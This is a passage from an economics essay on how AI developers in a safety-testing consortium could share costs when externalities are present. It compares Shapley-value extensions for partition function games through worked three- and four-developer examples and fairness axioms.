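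Outsiders may also benefit from shared standards. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, one of Anthropic's aims in the 2025 exercise was to establish best practices that companies could use straight away. OpenAI found the evaluations fairly easy to run but thought more standardisation would make the next round easier. A developer that arrives later can copy the methods and skip the failed attempts. This benefit is an externality if B and C would have produced incompatible methods working apart. If each would have published an equally usable method, A gains nothing from their merger.

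### How outsiders lose

Askell and colleagues argue that buyers of AI systems usually cannot judge how safe a system is, and so cannot adjust what they are willing to pay for it. A trusted safety certificate would partly solve that problem, but companies without one may lose customers to those that have one. Microsoft and Amazon could lose customers this way. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch at which the other companies' chief executives agreed the accord, but that neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed it.

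So far this is a prediction from theory, and the accord gives it only weak support. Microsoft is free to hire its own auditor, and the six signers have separate auditors and no joint certificate. In case 3 of the three-developer example, A loses customers to B and C because they have a joint certificate. If customers trusted two separate certificates just as much, A would lose the same amount whether B and C worked together or not, and the loss would not be an externality.

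Lawmakers may also base rules on the members' tests. The signers of the accord agreed that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." According to Stan's summary of reports in Semafor and Politico, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the text and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. If the accord became law, its signers would already comply, while a company with a different approach would have to change its methods. Under the present wording the change would be small, since most large companies could easily appoint an auditor and a board committee. The change could be much more expensive if the law required tests that the members had designed for their own models.

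Even this effect can be reversed. Askell and colleagues list regulatory certainty among the usual advantages of entering a market late. A small developer may prefer a law based on someone else's tests to several years of not knowing what the law will require.

Third, competition for expert staff may hurt outsiders. The Business Index describes a sharp rise in pay for the people who inspect AI systems. Six large companies that all want an auditor by the same date will tend to push that pay up further, making testing more expensive for everyone else. A real consortium with one shared auditor might instead ease the shortage of staff.

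### Whether staying out gains time

It is disputed whether one effect is positive or negative. If the members of a consortium delay a release to finish their tests, a rival that stays out may reach the market first. Askell and colleagues argue that careful development usually takes more time and money than careless development, and that the delay is especially harmful to a developer when being first is valuable. Bova and colleagues summarise earlier models of AI races in which companies trade safety against performance. Under a wide range of assumptions, companies in these models sacrifice safety to compete.

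The argument depends on the first company to enter the market having an advantage. Askell and colleagues state that their analysis covers pessimistic scenarios where this advantage is at least moderate, and they acknowledge that it may not exist. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some economists think this often outweighs the advantage of being first. If so, an outsider gains little by skipping the tests.

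The partition function requires comparing what happens when B and C test together with what happens when they test apart. A gains time if joint testing slows B and C, perhaps because they must agree on every result, and loses time if they finish sooner because they build each test only once. The 30-day window for government testing in the United States gives a rough idea of the scale. A member that waited for the whole window would lose at most a month, and less if it used the time for other preparations.

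*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, by Kapelko (2026), describes a different way for cooperation to harm an outsider. In Kapelko's model, developers that share computing power and data raise the value of their systems. They therefore release them sooner, with less time for safety research. The probability of a safe release is

$$1-e^{-\lambda\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the time spent on safety research and $\lambda$ is the speed at which that research makes progress. Every developer in the race suffers if a release goes wrong, including those that did not cooperate.

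For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 per year and cooperation cuts the research time from two years to eighteen months. The chance of an unsafe release then rises from about 37 to 47 percent, and outsiders are worse off. But if cooperation also raised $\lambda$ to 0.67, the chance would fall back to about 37 percent, and any further increase in $\lambda$ would benefit outsiders. Kapelko proposes to raise $\lambda$ by charging developers a fee for each cooperative deal and spending the money on safety research. This works only if the research does not also make AI systems more capable, because that would speed up the race again.

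The model concerns shared computing power and data, which speed up development much more directly than shared safety tests would, but the condition on safety research still matters for a testing consortium. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety methods also improve performance, and give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Outsiders would benefit if members used their test results mainly to make models safer, but might lose customers if the same results helped members build stronger products, even while the risk of an accident fell.

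### Whether two rival consortia could exist

Most entries in a large partition function describe situations with more than one consortium. This requires at least four developers, as when A and B might form one consortium while C and D form another. If at most one consortium can exist at a time, every developer outside it tests alone and the function has far fewer entries.

| Developers | Entries if any grouping can occur | Entries if at most one consortium can exist |
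|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 37 | 31 |
| 8 | 17,007 | 1,215 |
| 10 | 562,595 | 6,043 |

In the smaller table, a coalition of two or more developers has only one worth, because everyone outside it is alone. Externalities therefore affect only developers that test by themselves, each of which can have many worths, depending on which of the others have joined the consortium.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum and also signed the White House accord. Amazon and Microsoft belong only to the Forum, and Nvidia and SpaceX signed only the accord. A partition function cannot describe these overlapping memberships, because it places every player in exactly one coalition. An analyst could treat sharing information and hiring auditors as separate games, but that would work only if the benefits of one activity did not depend on who took part in the other.

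Cost is a reason to expect a single consortium within one country, since forming a second group would lose much of the saving from pooled testing. Competition law might lead to more than one consortium if regulators objected to a single body that included every large developer.

An American and a Chinese consortium are a more plausible pair. No Chinese company belongs to the Forum or signed the accord, and governments have strong reasons to keep some tests within their own borders. Bucknall and colleagues warn that testing whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involves information that matters to national security. A partner could learn from the tests or plant a hidden weakness in shared software. A country that leads in AI may also fear that cooperation would help its rival catch up.

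The division would probably not be complete. American and Chinese researchers co-write more AI papers than researchers from any other pair of countries, and in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control. Bucknall and colleagues think that shared protocols, and methods for verifying what an AI developer has done, are better suited to cooperation between rivals than most other safety research is. Two consortia might therefore use the same procedure for testing and reporting while each kept its most sensitive tests to itself.

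## Ways to measure what a developer contributes when it could go elsewhere

With externalities, a developer's marginal contribution to a coalition depends on where the developer goes when it leaves. In case 1 of the three-developer example, A and B are worth 12 million dollars as a pair. If B leaves and tests alone, A is left with nothing, so the coalition loses 12 million. If B joins C instead, they publish findings worth 9 million to A, so the coalition loses only 3 million. In case 3, the coalition again loses 12 million if B tests alone, but it loses 15 million if B joins C, because customers then ask for a certificate that A lacks.

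De Clippel and Serrano split such a loss into two parts. The intrinsic part is what the coalition loses when the leaver stays alone, which is 12 million dollars in both cases. The externality effect is the change in that loss when the leaver joins another group. It reduces A's loss by 9 million in case 1 and increases it by 3 million in case 3. Theorists disagree about how much of the externality effect to count in B's contribution.

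### One loss for each destination

*The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games*, by Oskar Skibski, Tomasz Michalak and Michael Wooldridge, gives the name elementary marginal contribution to the loss for one particular destination. Suppose player $i$ leaves coalition $S$ in partition $P$ and joins an outside group $T$, where an empty $T$ means that $i$ stays alone. Write $P^{i\to T}$ for the partition that results. The elementary marginal contribution is

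$$v(S,P)-v(S\setminus\{i\},P^{i\to T}).$$

There is one such number for each outside group the developer could join, and one more for staying alone. In the three-developer example, there are two when B leaves A. If A and B were a pair among ten developers and the other eight all tested separately, there would be nine.

An economist at Kobe University, Y. Fujinaka, proposed in an unpublished paper of 2004 to take a weighted average of these numbers. Hu and Yang (2010), in *An axiomatic characterization of a value for games in partition function form*, restate the definition. With a weight $\alpha_i$ for each destination, the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$ in $P$ becomes

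$$\sum_{T}\alpha_i(S\setminus\{i\},P^{i\to T})\,\bigl[v(S,P)-v(S\setminus\{i\},P^{i\to T})\bigr].$$

The weights must meet three conditions. They must not be negative, because otherwise a developer whose departure hurt every coalition could end up with a negative payoff. For each departure, they must add up to one, so that they can be read as the probabilities of the developer's possible destinations. They also must not depend on the developers' names.

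The condition about names keeps the rule impartial, but it also excludes information that would help predict where a departing developer would go. Suppose B and C have run tests together for years, and A has never worked with either. If B left A, it would probably join C, but if A left B, it would probably stay alone. Fujinaka's weights must be the same for both departures, because they can depend on the number and size of the outside groups but not on who belongs to them.

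### One set of weights, one value

Without weights, Shapley's axioms are too weak to settle the division, because the null player axiom rules out very little. Taken literally, it assigns zero only to a player whose moves never change the worth of any coalition, wherever the player goes, and few players are that irrelevant. *Sharing the surplus* (Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, 2004) shows that with three players the basic axioms leave one number free, the weight $w$ on the other two being together when a player is alone. Any value of $w$ gives a rule that satisfies the axioms, although the paper suggests keeping it between 0 and 1.

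Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge close the gap by applying the null player axiom to the weighted average. A player whose weighted marginal contribution to every coalition is zero receives nothing, even if some of its elementary contributions are positive and others negative. They prove that, once the weights are fixed, exactly one value satisfies efficiency, symmetry, additivity and this null player axiom. Fujinaka had already proved the corresponding result for Young's axioms, with a player's payoff depending only on its weighted marginal contributions. Both sets of axioms give the same formula.

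The story behind the formula reverses the one told for the ordinary Shapley value. All the players begin in a room and leave one at a time, in random order. Each leaver either joins a group that has already formed outside or starts a new one, with probabilities given by the weights. It receives the amount by which its departure lowers the worth of the group still inside. A player's value is the average of what it receives over all orders and all the groupings that may form outside:

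$$\varphi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\sum_{P}p_\pi(P)\,\bigl[v(R\cup\{i\},P_{R\cup\{i\}})-v(R,P_R)\bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ is the order of leaving, $R$ is the set of players still in the room just after $i$ leaves, and $P$ is the final partition of the players. $P_R$ is $P$ with the members of $R$ taken out of their groups and put back in the room together. The probability $p_\pi(P)$ is the product of the weights on all the moves that lead to $P$. As with the ordinary Shapley value, the payments in each run add up to $v(N)$.

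Having players leave the room one at a time works better than having them arrive, because the worth of the group in the room depends on how everyone else is grouped. If players arrived one at a time, we would still have to specify how those yet to arrive were grouped.

As in the proof for the ordinary Shapley value, additivity reduces the problem to simple tables, which here have a single nonzero entry. The argument starts with the grand coalition and works down to smaller coalitions. The spillover in case 1 is enough to illustrate how this works.

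If the only nonzero entry is an amount $x$ for all three developers together, symmetry gives each of them $x/3$. If the only nonzero entry is instead $x$ for A and B as a pair, we can find the payoffs by adding this table to the first one. In the combined table, A and B are still worth $x$ together after C leaves the full group, and C makes no difference anywhere else, so C receives zero. C gets $x/3$ from the first table, so it must get $-x/3$ from the pair's table. The payoffs in the pair's table add up to zero because the grand coalition is worth nothing there, so A and B receive $x/6$ each.

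The last step deals with the spillover, a table in which A has 9 million dollars when B and C are together and every other entry is zero. We add a second table that gives A and B $9w$ million as a pair. If B now leaves A, it joins C with probability $w$ and A has 9 million. Otherwise A has nothing. On average A has $9w$ million, the same as the pair had, so B's weighted contribution is zero. B receives $9w/6 = 1.5w$ million from the pair's table, so it must receive $-1.5w$ million from the spillover. The same holds for C, and A receives the balancing $3w$ million.

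### Five sets of weights

Pham Do and Norde (2002), in *The Shapley value for partition function form games*, made the simplest choice, which is that a leaver always stays alone, so $w=0$. The result, now known as the externality-free value, is the ordinary Shapley value of a table that lists what each coalition is worth when all outsiders are separate. It therefore ignores most of the partition function when there are many developers. De Clippel and Serrano, who derived the same value from Young's axioms, treat it as a reference point for judging the effect of externalities, not as a final division. That use is reasonable, but the value is harder to defend as a forecast of what developers would do after leaving.

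The MPW value has an intermediate $w$ and is named after Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, though Feldman had proposed it in 1996. Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge (2017), in *The Stochastic Shapley Value for Coalitional Games with Externalities*, explain it using a model from probability theory, the Chinese restaurant process. Customers enter a restaurant with unlimited tables one at a time, and each is equally likely to sit next to any customer already there or to start a new table. The $k$-th customer therefore joins a table of $b$ people with probability $b/k$ and sits alone with probability $1/k$. In this case, the customers are departing developers and the tables are the groups they form outside. The second developer to leave joins the first with probability one half, so with three developers $w=0.5$.

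Casajus and colleagues describe the same weights without the restaurant. When they remove a player from a coalition, they imagine it forming a link with one outsider chosen at random, or with itself, in which case it stays alone. Large groups attract more leavers simply because they contain more people to link with. If $m$ players have left, the probability that they are in groups of sizes $b_1, b_2, \dots$ is

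$$\frac{(b_1-1)!\,(b_2-1)!\cdots}{m!}$$

for each particular grouping, whoever left first.

E. M. Bolger's 1989 value ignores group size, so a player who leaves a coalition is equally likely to join any of the other existing groups or stay alone. Bolger began with games in which every coalition either wins or loses, and measured a player's power by counting the player's moves that turn a winning coalition into a losing one. Each of these moves counts once, whatever the size of the group the player joins. With three developers, the second to leave can only join the first or stay alone, so $w$ is again 0.5.

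*The extended and generalized Shapley value* (McQuillin, 2008) treats all outsiders as one group, which makes $w=1$, the opposite extreme from the externality-free value. This approach can be explained by imagining players arriving at a meeting, as long as those who have not arrived count as a single coalition. McQuillin concedes that this condition looks "somewhat ad hoc" and offers another explanation. In each of many periods, two randomly chosen coalitions merge and split the gain or loss equally. The final merger always joins two groups that together contain every player, and with enough periods the earlier groupings are never final.

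In Case 1, if B and C merge first, they have 14 million dollars as a pair and A has 9 million. Merging with A brings the total to 24 million, a gain of 1 million, so A ends up with 9.5 million and the pair with 14.5 million. This calculation doesn't use A's worth when all three are separate. Averaged over the three possible first mergers, A receives 10.5 million, the same as in the leaving story with $w=1$.

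Hu and Yang imagine a coalition breaking away from some earlier partition of all the players, and they weight every earlier partition equally. If A breaks away alone, there are five possible earlier partitions. B and C were together in two of them, the one with all three developers together and the one with A already separate from the pair. B and C stay together after A leaves, so $w=2/5$.

This is easily confused with a value that Albizuri, Arin and Rubio proposed in 2005, which Macho-Stadler and colleagues include in their survey. The 2005 value treats the partitions of the outsiders alone as equally likely, which gives 0.5 with three players. It can pay a developer for nothing, although it looks like the more natural average. Suppose a fourth developer, D, joins case 1 and never affects anyone's worth. B and C are together in two of the five partitions of B, C and D, so A alone is worth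 3.6 million dollars on average from the spillover. If D stands with A, only B and C are outside, and they are together in one of two partitions, so A and D are worth 4.5 million. D appears to add 0.9 million to A, and after the Shapley weight of one twelfth it receives 75,000 dollars. D would receive nothing under any of the five sets of weights above.

### What each would charge A, B and C

The payoffs in case 1, in millions of dollars, come from the six orders in which the developers can leave the room. Each developer receives the worth of the group in the room before that developer leaves, minus the expected worth of the group that remains.

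| Order of leaving | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| B, A, C | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 9w | 11 | 13 − 9w |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 9w | 12 − 9w | 12 |
| Average | 7.5 + 3w | 8 − 1.5w | 8.5 − 1.5w |

The spillover appears only in the two orders where A leaves last. In the order C, B, A, for example, B leaves A after C has already left. If B joins C, A keeps 9 million dollars, so B's departure takes away only $12-9w$ million on average.

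Each developer's cost share is its gross benefit of 12 million dollars minus its payoff. A therefore pays $12-(7.5+3w)=4.5-3w$ million, B pays $4+1.5w$ million and C pays $3.5+1.5w$ million. In case 3, the figure for A alone against B and C together is −3 million instead of 9 million, so each term in $w$ is a third as large and has the opposite sign. A then pays $4.5+w$ million, B pays $4-0.5w$ million and C pays $3.5-0.5w$ million.

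| Weights | w | Case 1: A, B, C pay | Case 3: A, B, C pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externality-free | 0 | 4.5, 4, 3.5 | 4.5, 4, 3.5 |
| Hu and Yang | 0.4 | 3.3, 4.6, 4.1 | 4.9, 3.8, 3.3 |
| MPW and Bolger | 0.5 | 3, 4.75, 4.25 | 5, 3.75, 3.25 |
| McQuillin | 1 | 1.5, 5.5, 5 | 5.5, 3.5, 3 |

Every row adds up to the bill of 12 million dollars. In case 1, A's share ranges from 1.5 to 4.5 million, depending on the value used, although the underlying figures are undisputed. The externality-free value charges A what it would pay if there were no spillover. The other values charge A less because it could do fairly well without joining, and B and C cover the difference. In case 3, exclusion would hurt A, so A pays more to join.

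The choice of weights makes no difference in case 2, where any of the three developers can receive the spillover. Each developer gains $3w$ million from its own chance to free ride and loses $1.5w$ million to each of the other two, so the adjustments cancel and everyone pays the externality-free share whatever $w$ is. The dispute over weights therefore concerns developers whose positions outside the consortium differ. If all the members could free ride equally well, the consortium could write the invoices without settling that dispute, at least with three members.

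A small externality can still matter a great deal if it is large compared with the gain from cooperating. Macho-Stadler and colleagues applied the MPW value to earlier estimates of the benefits of a climate agreement among six regions of the world. In the units of those estimates, the United States, Japan and the European Union together are worth 224.0 if the other three regions act separately and 224.9 if they form a second bloc, a difference of less than half a percent. But cooperation among all six regions adds only about 1.8 to the total they would have separately, so the externality is about half the gain they have to share.

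### Where MPW and Bolger part

With three developers, MPW and Bolger agree because at most one developer is outside when the second one leaves, and both give a group of one the same weight. With four, group size matters. If D leaves the room first, then C, then B, leaving A alone, C joins D with probability one half under both. If C and D are together, B joins them with probability two thirds under MPW, because B can link to C, link to D or stay alone, and two of those three options put B in their group. Under Bolger the probability is one half. If C and D are apart, both methods give B a one-third chance each of joining C, joining D and staying alone.

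| Grouping outside when A is alone | Externality-free | Hu and Yang | Bolger | MPW | McQuillin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C and D together | 0 | 2/15 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| C and D together, B alone | 0 | 3/15 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| B and D together, C alone | 0 | 3/15 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| B and C together, D alone | 0 | 3/15 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| All separate | 1 | 4/15 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

In Bolger's column, the three groupings of a pair and a single developer are not equally likely. C and D are more likely to be the pair because they left before B. If B had left first and D last, B and C would have been more likely to be the pair. The order in which developers leave does not affect the other four columns.

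If the order of departure makes no difference, an accountant can replace each coalition's several worths with their weighted average and use that in the ordinary Shapley formula. Macho-Stadler and colleagues call this the average approach, and they prove that it cannot produce Bolger's value, which requires keeping track of who left when.

The choice of weights can also change who pays. Suppose A gains 14.4 million dollars from published findings, but only when C and D test together and B tests alone. Under MPW, this raises A's payoff by 0.6 million and lowers each of the others' by 0.2 million. Under Bolger's weights, A gains 0.7 million, C and D still lose 0.2 million each, and B loses 0.3 million. B loses more because its departure is more likely to complete the grouping that benefits A. When there is already a pair outside, B stays alone half the time under Bolger's weights and a third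 of the time under MPW. Yet any of the three could eliminate A's gain by moving to a different group, so B's larger loss seems hard to justify.

### If only one consortium can exist

None of the five measures was designed for an industry with room for only one consortium. The externality-free weights correctly treat each developer outside the consortium as acting alone. But when one developer tests alone, the others can still form the consortium, and these weights exclude that possibility.

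The gap widens as the number of developers grows. If one of ten quits, the most obvious outcome is that the other nine carry on together. The five sets of weights give that outcome very different probabilities:

| Weights | Chance that a lone developer faces the other nine as one group |
|---|---|
| Externality-free | 0 |
| Hu and Yang | about 1 in 58,000 |
| Bolger | 1 in 256 |
| MPW | 1 in 9 |
| McQuillin | 1 |

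Only McQuillin's weights match the likely outcome for a lone developer, but they are wrong in every other case. When two developers test together, McQuillin puts the other eight in a second consortium, which by assumption cannot exist. *k-Coalitional Cooperative Games*, by Skibski, Matejczyk and colleagues, extends the Shapley value to games that limit how many coalitions can exist at once. If a developer on its own counts as a coalition, this limit differs from allowing only one consortium. A limit of two coalitions would then force all outsiders together, as McQuillin does, whereas a limit of one consortium keeps them apart.

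With exactly three developers there is no conflict, because a pair has only one outsider. We only have to choose $w$, the probability that B and C would go on testing together if A left. In case 1 they are worth 14 million dollars together and nothing apart, so they seem to have little reason to stop. As a forecast, $w$ should be close to 1, and A should pay close to 1.5 million. If there were a 30 percent chance that A's departure would end the project, for example because B and C could not agree on who should lead it, $w$ would be 0.7 and A would pay 2.4 million.

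Lekeas and Stamatopoulos allow a coalition to hold any probabilities about how outsiders will group themselves, including both extremes. They reason that large groups become less likely as the number of outsiders rises, because more players have to coordinate. This is plausible for developers who have never worked together, but less so for nine members of an existing consortium, who already share a contract and a test suite and would have to act to break up.

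A consortium with more than three members could try to combine the two realistic assumptions, treating outsiders as separate when a coalition has two or more members and as united when it has only one. With four developers, the theorem does not cover this combined rule, because no set of weights on single departures can produce it. By the time B leaves A, C and D have already left and are separate. B can join one of them but cannot bring them together.

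Its results can also be strange. If D is again added to case 1, needing no tests and offering nothing, A alone is worth 9 million dollars, because the other three are united and B and C's findings reach A. A and D together are worth nothing, because they count as the one consortium and B and C must work separately. D therefore appears to reduce A's value by 9 million dollars and, after the Shapley weight of one twelfth, owes 750,000 dollars towards tests it does not need. The only defence of this charge is that D would take up the only place for a consortium by pairing with A, and any other partner would have done the same.

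## The fairness axioms that choose between the measures

A consortium could choose its weights by predicting where a departing member would go. The members would probably disagree, since each prediction lowers somebody's bill and nobody can check it until a member leaves. Economists have therefore looked for axioms that determine how to divide the cost without such predictions. Efficiency and symmetry apply to partition functions unchanged, but the axiom about players that contribute nothing has to be revised.

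### Developers that contribute nothing

Macho-Stadler and colleagues give a payoff of zero only to a dummy player, which has no worth on its own and never changes the worth of any coalition, whichever group it joins or leaves. If we add to case 1 a developer D that needs no tests and has nothing to offer, D is a dummy player. Under the dummy player axiom, D neither receives nor pays anything, which seems hard to object to.

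Pham Do and Norde give zero to many more players. Their null player is also worth nothing on its own and adds nothing to a coalition it joins after being alone, but its moves between groups may affect others. However, *Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities* (Casajus, Funaki and Huettner, 2024) uses "null player" for what Macho-Stadler and colleagues call a dummy player.

Suppose B has a famous name but no testing skills, so no coalition gains anything by admitting it. But if B and C formed a pair, they would issue a joint certificate, and some of A's customers would delay buying. This would cost A 3 million dollars and earn B and C nothing. B is therefore a null player but not a dummy player. The MPW value pays B 250,000 dollars, purely because B could harm A by joining C. The null player axiom gives B nothing, which will appeal to anyone who thinks a consortium should not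 pay its members to refrain from doing damage.

That axiom has a serious drawback, though. Only the externality-free value satisfies it together with efficiency, symmetry and additivity, and under that value A pays 4.5 million dollars in case 1, although A could stay out and receive a spillover of 9 million.

A further condition, the strong dummy player axiom, is that adding an irrelevant developer D to the list should leave everyone else's bill unchanged. Macho-Stadler and colleagues criticise Bolger's value for violating this axiom, and case 1 confirms that it does. When A is the last developer left in the room, D's presence gives the others one more place to go, and the average chance that B and C are together falls from 1/2 to 4/9. A's cost share rises from 3 million to 3.125 million dollars, although D changes neither the tests nor their benefits. Under the MPW value, the chance stays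 at 1/2 and A still pays 3 million dollars.

### Equal power and the average approach

The dummy player axiom still allows many rules, so Macho-Stadler and colleagues also strengthen symmetry. In the earlier example with four developers, A gains 14.4 million dollars only if C and D test together and B tests alone. Ordinary symmetry requires equal treatment of C and D but does not determine B's payoff. The strong symmetry axiom requires the externality to affect the payoffs of B, C and D equally, because any of these developers could end A's gain by moving to a different group. Bolger's value violates this axiom because it takes more from B than from C or D.

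B might welcome this. Strong symmetry concerns only the effect on A, which B can cancel as easily as C and D can. C and D get separate credit for whatever they gain from their own tests, since that gain has its own entry in the partition function. This weakens the objection they could raise, that they do the testing while B only has to avoid interfering.

Macho-Stadler and colleagues also replace additivity with linearity, which also requires that multiplying every worth by a number multiplies every payoff by the same number. This requirement follows from the other axioms in ordinary games, but not in games with externalities. De Clippel and Serrano construct a rule that is efficient and symmetric, and under which a larger contribution never lowers a player's payoff, but which is not linear. In their example, three players divide a worth of 1, and two of them could gain 0.1 and 0.05 by staying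 out while the others cooperate. Because of these externalities, the player who could gain 0.05 must pay the others a small amount under the rule. If we multiply every figure by 60, as a change of currency might, the same player receives a small amount instead.

Efficiency, linearity, the dummy player axiom and strong symmetry together require the average approach, which applies the Shapley formula to weighted averages of each coalition's worths. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2016), in *Values for Environments with Externalities*, state the condition that the dummy player axiom places on the weights. If $\alpha(S,P)$ is the weight on partition $P$ in the average for coalition $S$, then

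$$\alpha(S\cup\{i\},P)=\sum_{T}\alpha(S,P^{i\to T}),$$

where the sum runs over every outside group $T$ that player $i$ could join, including the empty one. For example, the chance that B and C are together must be the same whether D stands with A or is somewhere outside. The value of Albizuri, Arin and Rubio breaks this condition, which is how D came to receive 75,000 dollars for nothing.

The weights may still depend on who the outsiders are. Navarro, Rémila and Solal (2025), in *Cooperative Games with Externalities, Marginalism and the Average approach*, find that an average approach based on marginal contributions needs weights that satisfy a consistency condition they call recursivity, but that the weights need not be symmetric. A consortium could therefore give extra weight to the possibility that B and C, who have tested together for years, would continue to do so. But it would have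 to give up symmetry, and A could object that its share of the cost depended on the relationship between B and C.

With three developers, the consistency condition allows any value of $w$, the chance that B and C are together when A is alone. Macho-Stadler and colleagues fix it with one more axiom, similar influence. Suppose A gains 9 million dollars in one game if B and C test together, and in an otherwise identical game if they test apart. B and C can each bring about or prevent A's gain in both games, so the axiom requires each of them to receive the same payoff in both. The possibility of A's gain lowers B's payoff by $1.5w$ million dollars in the first game and $1.5(1-w)$ million in the second, so B's payoffs are equal only if $w=1/2$. With more developers, the axiom fixes all the remaining weights and leaves only the MPW value.

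Similar influence is reasonable if nobody knows anything about B and C. In case 1 we know they have strong reasons to test together, but the axiom doesn't let the consortium use this information.

McQuillin derived $w=1$ from a different set of axioms. The most interesting is recursion, which Macho-Stadler and colleagues describe in their survey. It requires that the payoffs stay the same if we replace every worth in the table with what the rule would finally give that coalition, treating a merged pair as one player, and then apply the rule again.

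The MPW value fails this test in case 1. If B and C have already merged, A's entry in the new table is 9.5 million dollars, as in McQuillin's story of repeated mergers. If all three are still separate, A's entry is its MPW payoff of 9 million. When we replace the other entries in the same way and apply the MPW value again, A's payoff rises from 9 million to 10.125 million. With McQuillin's value, A receives 10.5 million both times.

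Recursion makes sense if everyone will join eventually, whatever happens in the meantime. Each temporary grouping is then worth what its members can expect from the final settlement. But a developer that leaves for good never reaches that settlement, so the argument for recursion is weakest if A carries out its threat to leave.

### Removing the externality from the payoff

De Clippel and Serrano follow Young's axioms instead of Shapley's. Their marginality axiom requires a player's payoff to depend only on its intrinsic contributions, meaning what each coalition loses when the player leaves and stays alone. B's bill could then reflect the loss of its cybersecurity engineers, but not the effects of those engineers joining C.

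Together with efficiency and anonymity (another name for symmetry), marginality prevents externalities from affecting payoffs, though this is not obvious. Let $x$ be A's worth when B and C are together, which is 9 million dollars in case 1 and −3 million in case 3. B's intrinsic contributions are the differences between the worth of a coalition that includes B and the worth of what is left after B goes off alone. Since A has $x$ only while B and C are together, $x$ is not part of any of these differences, and the same is true for C. By marginality, neither B's payoff nor C's can depend on $x$.

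A's own contributions do include $x$, because a coalition consisting only of A loses its whole worth when A leaves. Marginality would therefore let A's payoff vary with $x$. But the three payoffs must add up to 24 million dollars, so if B and C receive the same amounts when $x$ changes, A must too.

With four developers, the argument also needs anonymity. Let $y$ be A's worth when B and C are together and D is alone, and let $z$ be the worth of A and D as a pair when B and C are together. Neither number enters B's or C's intrinsic contributions, so neither affects their payoffs. D's payoff can depend on $y$ only through the difference $z-y$, which is the worth lost when D leaves the pair. A and D have the same role in producing $z$, so by anonymity a rise in $z$ would have to raise both their payoffs or lower both. This step also uses the fact that the three axioms together imply additivity.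 But the total is fixed and B's and C's payoffs don't change, so A's and D's payoffs cannot both rise or both fall. D's payoff therefore depends on neither $z$ nor $y$, and by efficiency A's payoff cannot depend on $y$ either.

De Clippel and Serrano prefer this derivation to one based on additivity because they find it easier to justify limiting the information a payoff may use than imposing a mathematical form on it. That seems right for B's payoff, but the result for A is harder to accept. Although no axiom treats A's spillover as irrelevant, it drops out of the calculation because B and C may not be asked to pay for it and nobody else has any money.

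### Limits on the effect of externalities

De Clippel and Serrano regard the externality-free value as a reference point, so they also ask how far a fair payoff could move from it. They begin with weak marginality, which lets a player's payoff depend on what coalitions lose when the player leaves, for every destination the player might choose. Many rules, including some that are not additive, satisfy this axiom together with efficiency and anonymity.

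All of these rules agree when externalities are symmetric, meaning that the effect on a coalition depends only on its size and the sizes of the other groups. Case 2, for example, can be split into a fully symmetric game and an ordinary game without externalities. In the symmetric game, each developer must receive a third of the 24 million dollars. In the ordinary game, A and C together are worth 1 million more than A and B, and B and C are worth 2 million more than A and B, which moves half a million from A to C. A, B and C therefore receive 7.5, 8 and 8.5 million under any of these rules. The result holds for any number of developers, so a large consortium whose members can all free ride equally well need not choose between the measures either.

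For other games, de Clippel and Serrano require monotonicity: if what coalitions lose from a player's departure rises or stays the same for every possible destination, the player's payoff must not fall. This does not fix the payoffs, but it does limit them. Let $e_i$ be the externality on developer $i$, which is its worth alone when the other two are together minus its worth alone when they are apart. With three developers, $i$ must receive at least its externality-free payoff plus

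$$\frac{\min(0,e_i-e_j)+\min(0,e_i-e_k)}{6},$$

and at most its externality-free payoff plus the same expression with max in place of min. Only the differences between the externalities matter.

In case 1, $e_A$ is 9 million dollars and the other two externalities are zero, so A's payoff must lie between 7.5 and 10.5 million. The table shows these limits, and those for the other two cases, as cost shares in millions of dollars.

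| | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: spillover to A | 1.5 to 4.5 | 4 to 5.5 | 3.5 to 5 |
| Case 2: spillover to all | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Case 3: exclusion harms A | 4.5 to 5.5 | 3.5 to 4 | 3 to 3.5 |

The ends of each range are the shares under $w=0$ and $w=1$, so monotonicity rules out none of the five sets of weights. But any rule that puts A's share in case 1 outside 1.5 to 4.5 million dollars will sometimes leave a developer worse off for contributing more. De Clippel and Serrano do not know whether their limits are the narrowest possible for more than three players.

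The oldest extension of the Shapley value, which Roger Myerson proposed in 1977, falls outside these limits. In case 1, it gives A, B and C payoffs of 13.5, 5 and 5.5 million dollars. A would be paid 1.5 million to join, while B and C would pay 7 million and 6.5 million, which together is more than the whole bill. The formula amounts to setting $w=2$, so it takes twice A's worth when B and C are together and subtracts A's worth when they are apart.

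The subtraction can reduce a developer's payoff because it improved its tools. Suppose A improves its own tools so that it would gain 3 million dollars, instead of nothing, if all three developers tested separately. Myerson's value then lowers A's payoff by 1 million dollars, even though none of A's contributions has fallen. A developer that expected this would have a reason to hide the improvement.

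The trouble comes from how Myerson identifies players that contribute nothing. He calls a group a carrier if we can work out every coalition's worth from the carrier's members alone, after splitting each coalition into carrier members and others. He then gives the carrier the whole worth of the grand coalition. Suppose the only gain in an industry is 1 million dollars, which goes to A alone when B and C are together, and to all three jointly when they are united. A is then a carrier and receives the full amount, although B or C could destroy A's gain by leaving the other.

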